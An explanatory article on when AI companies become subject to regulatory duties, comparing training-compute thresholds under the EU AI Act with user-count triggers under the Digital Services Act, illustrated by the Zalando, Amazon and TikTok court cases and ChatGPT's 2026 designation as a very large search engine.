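# User Reach, Market Impact and Deployment Scale as Triggers for AI Obligations

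## What a reach-based trigger is and why it is used beside training compute

A reach-based trigger is a legal rule that places duties on a company once its product's use, customer numbers, revenue or public exposure passes a stated level. Reach means the number of people or organisations that use an AI model or service. Such rules are common outside AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, gives two American examples. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from some record-keeping duties under federal labour law. EU platform law places extra duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission applied that rule to a chatbot,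 ChatGPT, for the first time.

Laws written specifically for AI have mostly used the amount of computation that went into training a model, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did and the EU's AI Act does. Reach-based and compute-based rules measure very different things, and both can now apply to the same company at once.

### Training compute and presumptions

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one calculation on numbers with a decimal point.

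*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which can perform 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or a tenth as many for ten weeks. Real chips run below their rated speed, so the true number is higher. The paper estimates that renting chips for a run of that size would cost about $7 million, but this assumes a rental rate it calls optimistic and excludes staff and earlier experiments. The European Commission puts the cost of training such a model in the tens of millions.

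A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which duties begin, or above which the law presumes something that leads to duties. A presumption treats a claim as true once someone shows a specified fact, unless the other side disproves the claim. The AI Act uses a presumption because its stricter tier is meant for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and capability is hard to measure and easy to dispute. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may then try to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

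The argument for using training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as a proxy for risk rests on a chain of correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. None of these correlations is tight, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only a very crude proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes the same view and proposes using compute only as a first filter to select models for closer examination.

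Measuring training compute requires a rule for what to count, even though compute seems to be a physical quantity. The AI Act's recitals, which explain the articles that follow, include the compute used for synthetic data and for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to particular uses. Heim and Koessler would exclude fine-tuning. In 2024 it usually took about 1% of the compute of the main training run, and other companies fine-tune the same model many times, so including it would require a new count for each version.

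### Models, services and the companies around them

Training compute is measured for a model, but laws that count users mostly count them for a service. Models and services are easy to confuse because companies often sell them under similar names.

ChatGPT is a service made up of a website, an app, user accounts and the software behind them. The model inside it has changed many times, and one version was called gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. It defines an AI system as something that takes inputs and produces outputs, and such a system usually has an interface. Most people who use a system could not name the model version behind it.

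Several companies may stand between a model and a member of the public. The developer trains the model and may run its own app. It may also sell access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Cloud companies also resell this access, as Amazon does with Anthropic's Claude. Under the Act, a company that builds a model into its own product is a downstream provider, and an organisation that then uses the product in its work is a deployer. If the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its parameters, anyone can download them and offer a service without the developer's involvement.

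This matters for counting because different companies in the same chain know different numbers. The developer knows the training compute, while the company that runs an app knows how many people opened it last month. A developer selling through an API may see only one customer, even if that customer has a million users, and the developer of an open-weight model may not see any users.

### The five parts of a trigger

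*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. Most disputes about real triggers concern details that this description leaves out, so it is more useful to split a trigger into five parts: the unit counted, the level, the period, who reports, and what follows. The table applies them to the AI Act's compute threshold and to the user threshold in the Digital Services Act, the EU's platform law.

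| Part | Compute threshold | User threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | One arithmetic operation in training | One person in the EU who uses the service |
| Level | More than 10^25 | At least 45 million |
| Period | None; the count is a running total | A month, as an average |
| Who reports | The company responsible for the model | The company that runs the service |
| What follows | A presumption, then model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity duties | Designation by the Commission, then duties that include assessing systemic risks |

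The period over which users are counted can decide whether a law applies. Suppose 60 million people each use a tax chatbot once, spread evenly over the year. The service has 60 million yearly users but 5 million monthly ones. A threshold between those two numbers would cover the service if the law counted users by the year, but not if it counted them by the month. Training compute doesn't have this problem because it is a cumulative total of operations. A user count can also fall, so a law that relies on one needs a rule for when companies stop being covered.

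Reporting is a weak point of both reach and compute triggers, because the company subject to the duty also supplies the figure for its own reach or compute. The Californian working group points to an earlier New York rule on AI that let each company decide whether it was covered, and very few decided that they were.

Heim and Koessler sensibly argue that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and less final the duties it triggers should be. A rough count can justify requiring a notification or an evaluation, but it is a poor basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

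### Four kinds of reach-based trigger

The most familiar reach-based trigger counts individual users, as platform law does. Another counts business customers. For example, Annex XIII of the AI Act includes high market impact among its criteria for placing a model in the stricter tier, and presumes that a model has such impact at 10,000 registered business users. Business customers are fewer and easier to list than individuals, but a bank with ten million account holders and a two-person consultancy each count as one customer.

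Another kind of trigger is based on revenue or market power. Some Californian and South Korean rules use a company's revenue, and competition authorities ask whether a firm holds a market position that others cannot easily challenge. Revenue is a rather indirect sign of reach, since a free product can be very widely used and earn little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* classes revenue as a property of the developer and cautions against developer-based measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry. Small firms can build very influential models (the report's example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek), while a huge company from another industry may only be trying AI out.

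The remaining kind of trigger depends on whether a service is open to the public at all. This is the main test in Chinese regulation of generative AI. Such a rule has a unit and a consequence but hardly any level. It covers a service with a thousand public users, but not a tool that a company keeps for its own staff, however many staff it has.

### Before release and after release

The basic difference between compute and reach is when they can be measured. A developer plans and budgets for a large training run in advance, so it can estimate the compute before training starts and calculate it before anyone outside uses the model. A user count exists only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a law cannot sensibly require particular training data practices from a developer that learns only after deployment that the law covers it. A user count also cannot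 trigger a duty to secure a model against theft during training, because the model has no users yet.

Training compute also describes the model itself, while reach describes how widely the model is used and can grow tenfold in a year without any change to the model. In a rough ranking of eleven possible metrics, Heim and Koessler rate the correlation of training compute with risk as medium, and that of user numbers as high for some risks and low for others. More users mean more accidents and, to some extent, more misuse, but user numbers are a poor measure of the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, or that someone steals it before release.

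Two hypothetical models show how compute and reach thresholds can cover different systems. The small model was trained with 10^24 FLOP and is part of a free app with 50 million users in the EU. The large model was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and serves 200 researchers. A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers only the large model, while a threshold of 45 million users covers only the small one.

Each ranking is right for a different kind of harm. If either model gives seriously harmful advice to one user in 100,000 each year, the small model, with 50 million users, harms 500 people a year, while the large one, with 200 users, harms one person about every 500 years. But if the large model can help a skilled person shut down a power grid and the small one cannot, one bad actor among the large model's 200 users is enough to cause that harm, regardless of how many people use the small model.

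A law that requires both high compute and high reach therefore covers neither model in the pair, while a law that requires only one of the two covers both. The AI Act leans towards the second design. Under *Recital 111*, a general-purpose model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach".

The fullest argument for using reach as a criterion comes from Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a given model, so someone who only reads an AI-written article does not count. Their main concern is bias. A model that leans slightly to one side whenever people ask it about a political question has a trivial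 effect in any one conversation, but over millions of conversations it may shift what a society believes. This can happen even if the model is far from the technological frontier and nobody misuses it.

Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They say its harms are less severe than the worst that frontier capabilities might cause, but are "almost certainly materialising right now". Their examples are hypothetical, so their case that reach can cause harm is stronger than their case for how large that harm is. They also acknowledge that a trigger based only on reach would cover more companies with weaker models, and could draw attention away from what some people regard as the most serious dangers.

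Training compute has become a less reliable guide at the upper end. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Anthropic now suggests a threshold of 10^25. Better algorithms do not distort a user count in this way, which is one reason to use both triggers. But a user count cannot replace a compute threshold, because even the most capable model has no outside users before its release.

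Reach is also harder to verify than training compute. The data centre that hosts a training run can confirm roughly how much compute it used without seeing the model's design. Röttger and colleagues find no adequate outside measure of user numbers. Downloads, search traffic and press coverage track popularity rather than the number of users, and surveys fail because people do not know which model version they are using, so the only remaining source is the companies' own records.

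Every law of this type therefore raises the same questions. Does it count people, accounts, companies or money? Who besides the company can check the figure? How long after release do the duties begin, and how much harm could occur before then? Which models or services does it cover that a compute threshold would miss?

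## How platform law counts users: the Zalando case

The Digital Services Act covers services that host or pass on other people's content, such as social networks, online marketplaces and search engines. It places extra duties on services that reach 45 million users, but counting those users proved difficult. When the European Commission first applied the threshold, in 2023, the German fashion retailer Zalando had two user counts for its website, 83 million and about 31 million. The extra duties applied only if the larger count was right.

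### From a visit to a designation

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) counts "active recipients", which Article 3 defines separately for platforms and search engines. On a platform, an active recipient is anyone who asks it to host information or is "exposed to" information there, so people who upload videos and people who watch them both count. On a search engine, it is anyone who submits a query and sees the results. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, with 159.1 million declared EU users, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

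Under Recital 77 of the Act, a person counts as a user after one visit in the period, even if they do not register, click, comment or buy anything. Someone who uses both the website and the app should count once, if the company can tell that it is the same person. The company may leave out bots if it can spot them without collecting more personal data. It should also leave out people who only saw the platform's content in a search result or through a link elsewhere. Companies do not have to track individuals to produce the count, although tracking is the most reliable way to remove duplicates.

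The 45 million threshold applies to a service's average monthly active recipients over six months. A service with 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 and 50 million active recipients in successive months averages exactly 45 million, so it meets the threshold even though it was below it for the first three months. Under Article 24(2), platforms and search engines had to publish their averages by 17 February 2023 and at least every six months after that. Airbnb's *Information on average monthly active recipients in the European Union*, for example, reports an average of about 33.5 million for August 2023 to January 2024.

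The threshold of 45 million is about 10% of the EU's population. Under Article 33, the Commission must reset it to 10% if the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level.

Designation can take less than ten weeks, as the chronology in the General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) shows. Amazon announced on 17 February 2023 that its EU store had more than 45 million active recipients. Five days later the Commission sent Amazon its preliminary findings and notified Luxembourg, where the company has its EU seat. Luxembourg did not object, and Amazon replied in March without disputing that it met the threshold. The Commission designated the store on 25 April.

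The extra duties begin four months after the company receives the decision. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for independent audits, and offer a version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. It must also keep a public archive of its advertisements, give researchers access to some of its data, and pay the Commission a yearly fee. The Commission ends a designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year. It ended the designation of the adult site Stripchat in May 2025.

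The Act does not set a method for counting users. Article 33(3) allows the Commission to set one in a delegated act, which is secondary law that the Commission writes after consulting national experts and that the European Parliament or the Council can block. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had not done so for designation, according to Garot (2026), *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*. It had issued only guidelines, in January 2023, so each company chooses its own way of counting.

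### Zalando's two numbers

Zalando sells clothes and cosmetics on its website, and outside sellers offer other products there through its Partner Programme. Only the Partner Programme is an online platform under the Act, because it is the only part of the site where Zalando publishes information supplied by others. Zalando argued that the programme was not a platform either, since Zalando checks and edits what the sellers send. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, disagreed, because the edited information still comes at least partly from the sellers.

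The relevant number was therefore how many people saw partner sellers' information, which nobody knew. Zalando had reported that about 83.3 million people a month used the whole site, according to Courthouse News' *Court compels online fashion giant Zalando to follow EU's toughest digital rules* (2025). It estimated the partner sellers' audience from the value of the goods they sold. The estimate was about 31 million according to A&L Goodbody's legal analysis, *Zalando v Commission* (2025), and "around 30 million" according to the Court's press release.

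The Commission used the 83 million figure to designate Zalando in April 2023. Zalando sued, and the General Court upheld the designation on 3 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025), the court reasoned that the Commission could treat all visitors as having seen partner information because Zalando could not separate those who had from those who had not. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, the site had a single page for it, with the same text and pictures whoever the seller was. Shoppers learned who was selling only after choosing, for example, a size.

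A share of sales is a poor substitute for a share of visitors, because visitors who open more pages are more likely to see partner information. Zalando's smaller figure is about 37% of the larger one. If 37% of product pages carry partner information and everyone opens one page at random, 37% of visitors see it, which gives Zalando's 31 million. If everyone opens two, the share is 1 − 0.63², or 60%, which is 50 million people and above the threshold. At ten pages it is 99%. On these assumptions, Zalando's figure is about right only if hardly anyone looks at more than one product. Real shoppers do not browse at random, however, and some may look only at brands that Zalando sells itself.

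In practice, the burden fell on Zalando, because the Court did not require the Commission to show that 45 million people had actually seen partner offers. Zalando had to choose a reliable method, and A&L Goodbody explain that it was free to count only the visitors who had seen partner information if it had a reliable way to do so. It had none, so the full number stood, much as if the law presumed that every visitor counts.

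That seems fair, since Zalando designs the pages and holds the visitor records. But it means page layout can affect whether a mixed business is "very large". A shop with the same sales might have had a much lower count if it had kept its partners' goods in a separate section.

The judgment also limits which users companies may leave out of their counts. In a passage that Garot quotes, the Court held that companies may not exclude people who have seen the platform's content merely because those people have not registered or bought anything, have been inactive for a time, have refused cookies or came through an app. Visitors from countries where the company does not deliver count too, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's commentary, *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act*. Companies may exclude accidental visits, and they often do so by setting a minimum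 visit length, which ranges from 3 to 45 seconds. Zalando's was 10. The Court accepted the range because people use different services in different ways.

Zalando complained that such loose rules left companies unsure of their legal position and let others count users differently. The Court replied that one definition has to fit many kinds of platform. If some companies count badly, the problem may be how they apply the Act rather than the Act itself. The lack of a delegated act did not help Zalando's case either.

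Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. The appeal, case C-724/25 P, was still pending at the end of July 2026. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) summarises its six grounds, including that the General Court wrongly presumed that users had seen partner content and that it reversed the burden of proof. Retail Insight Network reports that Zalando has also warned that the ruling could extend the Act to almost every online service, from media to supermarkets and tourism. This looks exaggerated, at least for designation, since few supermarkets have 45 million online visitors a month.

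### Amazon's challenge to size as a measure of risk

Amazon accepted that it was over the threshold but challenged the threshold itself in case T-367/23. It argued that marketplaces do not cause systemic risks, however large they are, because they do not depend on each other. One bank's failure, by contrast, can spread to other banks. Amazon said that the advertisements and reviews on a marketplace are mostly about products, so they pose little risk to elections or public debate. It also claimed that dangerous products do not spread faster on a bigger site, and that illegal products are more likely to appear on small marketplaces, which have less of a reputation to protect.

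The General Court dismissed Amazon's case on 19 November 2025. It held that "systemic" in the Digital Services Act refers to risks for society as a whole, whether or not the companies form a system. Amazon conceded that sellers could offer illegal products on marketplaces, and it had no evidence for its claim about how dangerous products spread. When a marketplace has more users, more people can also buy those products.

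Amazon and a German trade association supporting it proposed less burdensome alternatives. The law could have used qualitative criteria, such as a service's effect on society, or copied the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Under that act, as under the AI Act, passing the numerical thresholds creates only a rebuttable presumption. Under the Digital Services Act, a company can dispute the count or whether its service is a platform, but it cannot avoid the extra obligations by showing that its service is safe. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria when it drafted the law but rejected them as slower, more costly and less certain, and the judges accepted that reasoning.

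The ruling is weaker evidence of a link between size and risk than it may appear, because the Court overturns a measure involving political and economic choices only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". The judges decided that EU lawmakers were entitled to link size with risk, but did not measure how strong the link is.

Even if Amazon's point about small marketplaces is true, it may not help Amazon much. If a small marketplace sells unsafe phone chargers at ten times the rate of a large one but has a hundredth of the customers, the large one still sells ten times as many unsafe chargers. A higher rate of unsafe sales offsets a smaller number of customers only if the two differences are about equal, and online services differ enormously in size.

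Amazon said it intended to appeal. In a statement quoted in The Star's *EU court dismisses Amazon's request to scrap EU tech label* (2025), it argued that the category was meant for very large companies that earn their revenue mainly from advertising and distribute speech and information.

### The Meta and TikTok fee cases

Meta and TikTok went to court over the fees that designated services pay for the Commission's supervision. The fees charged in 2025 came to about €54.8 million, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Each service's fee depends partly on its number of active recipients, so the size of that number matters, not only whether it exceeds 45 million.

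For the 2023 fees, the Commission decided it could not reliably compare the companies' own figures. The companies had used different methods and data, and some claimed confidentiality. It instead used data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, applied one method to every service, and attached that method to each fee decision. TikTok objected that this created a second user count, different from the one it had reported under the Act.

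The General Court accepted much of the Commission's approach on 10 September 2025, in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025) (T-58/24) and a parallel ruling for Meta (T-55/24). It held that the Commission could use a common method and outside data, and did not have to prefer the companies' figures. But it also held that a method so central to the fee belonged in a delegated act, which requires the Commission to consult national experts and allows the Parliament or the Council to object. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny by setting out the method in an annex to individual decisions. The Court annulled the fee decisions but kept their effects in place while the Commission fixes the problem.

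A Commission spokesperson called this a "purely formal correction", PYMNTS reported. It may prove more than formal, because the Court also held that the number of active recipients must have the same meaning throughout the Act. Garot concludes that the Commission must now adopt a single method for publication, designation and fees, although Article 33(3) only allows it to do so.

This reading is plausible but goes a little beyond what the judges had to decide. The fee rules expressly require a delegated act with a detailed method, while the designation rules do not. A week earlier, the same court had upheld Zalando's designation without such an act. But once an official method for fees exists, companies with close to 45 million users will find it hard to defend a very different method.

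The Commission has at most 12 months to comply from the date the judgments become final. It has appealed both (C-744/25 P and C-745/25 P), which delays that date.

### Can companies be trusted to count their own users?

A company near the threshold has a reason to undercount its users, since designation brings audits, fees and a lot of work. It may be able to do so without lying, because raising the minimum visit length from 3 seconds to 45 lowers the count, and both are within the range the Court described.

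Many companies do not publish a number. Hoppy's *Digital Services Act* (2024), a notice on its website, states only that its average number of users is "well below 45 million". Mason Hayes & Curran point out that the General Court noted this practice without criticising it. Outsiders cannot tell from such a notice whether a service has 2 million users or 30 million, or how fast it is growing.

Visitors who are not logged in can be overcounted, as when one person uses a phone and a laptop, or undercounted, as when a family shares a tablet. The General Court preferred overcounting, so a company that cannot remove duplicates or bots without more tracking must leave them in. The court reasoned that an overestimate is no problem for designation, because designation depends on a threshold and not on the exact number, whereas an underestimate would work against the Act's aims.

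That is true of a service with 83 million users, or 5 million, but not of one near the threshold. The gaming platform Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, declared 46.6 million users, according to Rijo. A count 3.5% lower would have put it below the threshold, and a different minimum visit length could plausibly make that much difference. Reddit, also designated that day, declared 57.2 million and was further above the threshold. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* that smaller and mixed services face the same uncertainty. Overcounting can also raise a service's fee if the Commission uses the company's own figure.

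A company cannot avoid designation just by publishing a low user count. Under Article 24(3), the Commission or the national regulator can ask for an up-to-date count and an explanation of the data behind it. Article 33(4) also allows the Commission to designate a service using "any other information available", which can include outside estimates. In the TikTok case, the General Court found no order of preference among these sources. That finding concerned the fee rules, but the judges noted that the designation rules list the same sources.

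Outside estimates also have problems. The judges in the TikTok case did not rule on the accuracy of the Sensor Tower and Similarweb data, because the fee decision had already failed on procedural grounds. They also stressed that fees depend on how services compare with one another, which is easier to estimate than whether one service has 44 or 46 million users. If every estimate were 10% too high, each service's share of the total would stay the same, but a service with 42 million users would appear to have 46.2 million, and the Commission could designate it by mistake.

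Self-reporting is hard to replace because the company has the most direct records of who visits. Zalando lost its case on a figure it had supplied itself. A common counting method would probably help more than having someone else count. If every service used the same rules for short visits and duplicates, and published its actual number of users, the Commission could compare each company's figure with outside estimates and ask about the ones that differ most.

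## ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine

OpenAI publishes an EU user count for "ChatGPT search", the part of ChatGPT that looks things up on the web, but none for ChatGPT as a whole. By October 2025 that count was so far above the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million that disputes over how to count short visits or duplicate visitors could not have brought it below. The European Commission took another ten months to designate ChatGPT. The Act's stricter tier covers only online platforms and online search engines, and ChatGPT does not obviously fit either category.

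### From 11 million users to designation

OpenAI launched the search feature in October 2024 and has reported these averages for it:

| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

Only the last figure still appears on OpenAI's disclosure page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, but the others are available in press reports. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the first two, taking the 11.2 million from an archived copy of the page. The count nearly tripled between March and September 2025 but rose by only about a sixth in the latest half-year.

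OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that officials were assessing the figure and that language models needed case-by-case analysis, GDN Online reported. On 2 February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to finish its assessment in the first quarter, according to Stieffatre's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. The Commission missed that target and was still working on the classification when OpenAI published the 159.1 million figure on 27 April, according to Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026).

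The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. Press reports give different dates for the end of OpenAI's four-month compliance period. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, and PPC Land (2026) gives the end of December. The Commission's press release gives January 2027, which fits four months from 31 August.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission and OpenAI had already been treating ChatGPT as subject to the Act's general obligations for search engines since 2024. By publishing a user count, which the Act requires only of platforms and search engines, OpenAI had partly accepted the search engine label.

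### Can a service that writes answers be a search engine?

Article 3(j) of the Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people enter queries to search, in principle, all websites. The service must return results "in any format" in which people can find related information. The argument for including ChatGPT is based more on what the service does for the user than on the technology behind it.

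*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) makes the most detailed case that ChatGPT is an online search engine. It argues that a written summary is a way of presenting search results, just as a list of links is. ChatGPT does not search every website because publishers can opt out, but the same is true of Google, which indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. People can also make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine. Recital 119 of the AI Act also treats chatbots that search the web and combine the results into a single answer as a possible form of online search engine.

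*Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) makes a similar argument based on the Commission's past practice. When the Commission fined the social network X in December 2025, it interpreted the word "provider" by substance rather than formal classification, and the article proposes reading "search engine" the same way. No court had yet interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI when the article appeared.

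The European Commission's published reasoning is very short. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* states that ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. This seems right for answers that ChatGPT builds from a live web search. Google and Bing now put AI-written summaries among their results, and it would be odd if a company could avoid the Act by summarising web pages instead of listing them.

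ChatGPT is harder to classify as an intermediary. The Act regulates companies that transmit, temporarily store or host other people's content, and it does not name search engines in any of those three groups. Marco Bassini, a law scholar at Tilburg University, explains in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that an intermediary is supposed to be neutral towards the content it handles. ChatGPT writes most of its content itself, which is closer to what an editor does. Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in 2023 that users of such models request information but hardly provide it, so the models cannot be hosting services. They relied on an EU court ruling that a host can lose its neutral position by promoting its users' content, and writing the content goes much further than promoting it.

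Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT does store material that users supply, namely their prompts and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. This may be enough to make ChatGPT a hosting service. They say the key risks arise from prompts and custom GPTs. But nearly all their examples concern chatbots' answers, such as biased statements, bad medical advice and replies that reinforce a user's delusions, rather than the stored material, which fits the legal category best.

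Lorente and Gardhouse's argument is weakest where ChatGPT answers without searching the web. They suggest that a model's parameters work somewhat like an index, because both let a system answer open-ended questions with information from the internet. But an index leads back to particular pages, and they accept that a model's knowledge usually cannot be traced to particular sources. In addition, Recital 119 covers chatbots "to the extent" that they search websites, which suggests that a chatbot is not a search engine when it answers without searching.

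The Commission could have designated ChatGPT as a platform instead. Anyone with an account can find and use the public custom GPTs, so these probably meet the Act's test of spreading users' content to the public, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people in the EU use them. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that a platform designation would have helped OpenAI, because platform law shields companies from liability for content that users upload. If ChatGPT were a platform, its answers might look like other people's content. That risk seems small, since a designation based on custom GPTs would not make the model's own answers user uploads.

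### Search, chat and the model behind both

OpenAI counted the users of ChatGPT search, but the Commission designated "ChatGPT". Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the 159.1 million search users as only part of ChatGPT's EU user base, though that part could be very large. Lorente and Gardhouse report that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, but the article they cite for this is about company culture, so the figure is unreliable. The share of queries is also a poor guide to the share of users, because a person counts as a search user after one search in a month. If each prompt had a 10% chance of triggering a search, someone who sent 20 prompts a month would have an 88% chance of being counted.

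Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user because ChatGPT can run a search without the user requesting one. Counting them all would not change the designation, but it could raise OpenAI's supervision fee.

More importantly, the duties may not cover conversations that involve no search. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Politico, describes a narrow reading under which the Act should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the same person then discusses whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, called ChatGPT "much more than a search engine" and said that the Act's strictest obligations miss risks such as emotional dependency.

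The Commission has previously designated only part of a service. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. Lacourt (2026) reports in *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA* that the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to large audiences, which it distinguished from private messaging. If the Commission treats ChatGPT the same way, the duties would cover search but not chat.

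The comparison with Snapchat is not very close. Private messages fall outside the definition of a platform because they do not go to the public. The definition of a search engine does not require anything to go to the public, and most searches are private anyway. Snapchat's users also know whether they are posting publicly or writing to a friend. ChatGPT has one text box for everything, and it may search the web for its third reply in a conversation about a medical symptom but not for its fourth.

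Article 34(1) may be another way to regulate the chat function. It requires OpenAI to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service and of "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat could count as one. In its press release, the Commission likewise mentions powers to investigate any related system.

This works well for the model but less well for chat as a whole. The model helps decide when to search, chooses what to use from the results and writes the answer, so OpenAI can hardly assess the search function without assessing the model. If the model is politically biased, its summaries of election news will probably be biased in the same way. But a conversation that never leads to a search need not affect what anyone finds. If belonging to the same app were enough to make two functions "related", Snapchat's messaging would be related to its social network, and separating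 them would have achieved little. Memory features make chat and search harder to separate, since details from an old conversation can shape a later search.

Bassini expects the Commission to be able to require safeguards for users' mental well-being inside the app, including emergency mechanisms, but he says it is unclear whether the Act will apply to all of ChatGPT or only to its search features. The text of the decision might settle this, but it was still unpublished on 6 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large platforms and search engines). The wait could be long, because the Commission has not published its December 2023 decision on Pornhub either.

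### What OpenAI must do

From January 2027, OpenAI must assess ChatGPT's systemic risks every year. It must also do so before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on them, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The risks include illegal content and harm to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must then reduce the risks it finds and meet the other duties of a very large service. The Commission and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervise compliance, and the Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

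The duties to assess and mitigate risks come closest to regulating the model itself. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that these duties let the Commission examine everything from training data to how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. If a new model gave worse answers about voting rules, OpenAI would have to address the problem, but it could do so by retraining the model, adding a filter or making ChatGPT search an official website first. It is unclear how often OpenAI must repeat the assessment. Slaughter and May note that AI services change quickly through model updates and that companies have little guidance. OpenAI would have to assess risks almost continuously if every update counted as a new feature with a critical impact, but if none did, a model could change a great deal between yearly assessments.

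The yearly audits check whether OpenAI has met its duties under the Act, not what the model can do.

Researcher access could produce evidence of how the model behaves in practice. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study systemic risks. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites. The same question applies to ChatGPT. Verfassungsblog cites a finding by the company TollBit that people click through from chatbots to websites 95.7% less often than from traditional search. Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers access to publicly available data, but this will probably help less with ChatGPT than with a social network, because most of ChatGPT's answers are visible only to the person who asked.

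Article 39 requires OpenAI to keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows, a duty that has little to do with the model. OpenAI must publish each advertisement with the advertiser's name, the targeting criteria and the number of people it reached, and keep the entry for a year after the advertisement last ran. It began showing advertisements to some European users in August 2026, only weeks before the designation, and at first chose them by conversation topic, general location and type of device.

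The duty to offer recommendations without profiling (using personal data to predict what someone wants) could affect ChatGPT's answers. Bassini asks where, if anywhere, a chatbot has a recommender system. If ChatGPT "recommends" whenever it adapts a reply using information about the user, OpenAI might have to offer a version without this personalisation.

These duties apply only to ChatGPT, not to chatbots that other companies build by buying access to the same model through OpenAI's API. The AI Act regulates the model directly, but Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that its guidance focuses more on "so-called existential risks" than on fundamental rights. A risk such as a teenager's dependence on such a chatbot could therefore be a low priority under the AI Act and fall outside the strictest part of the Digital Services Act.

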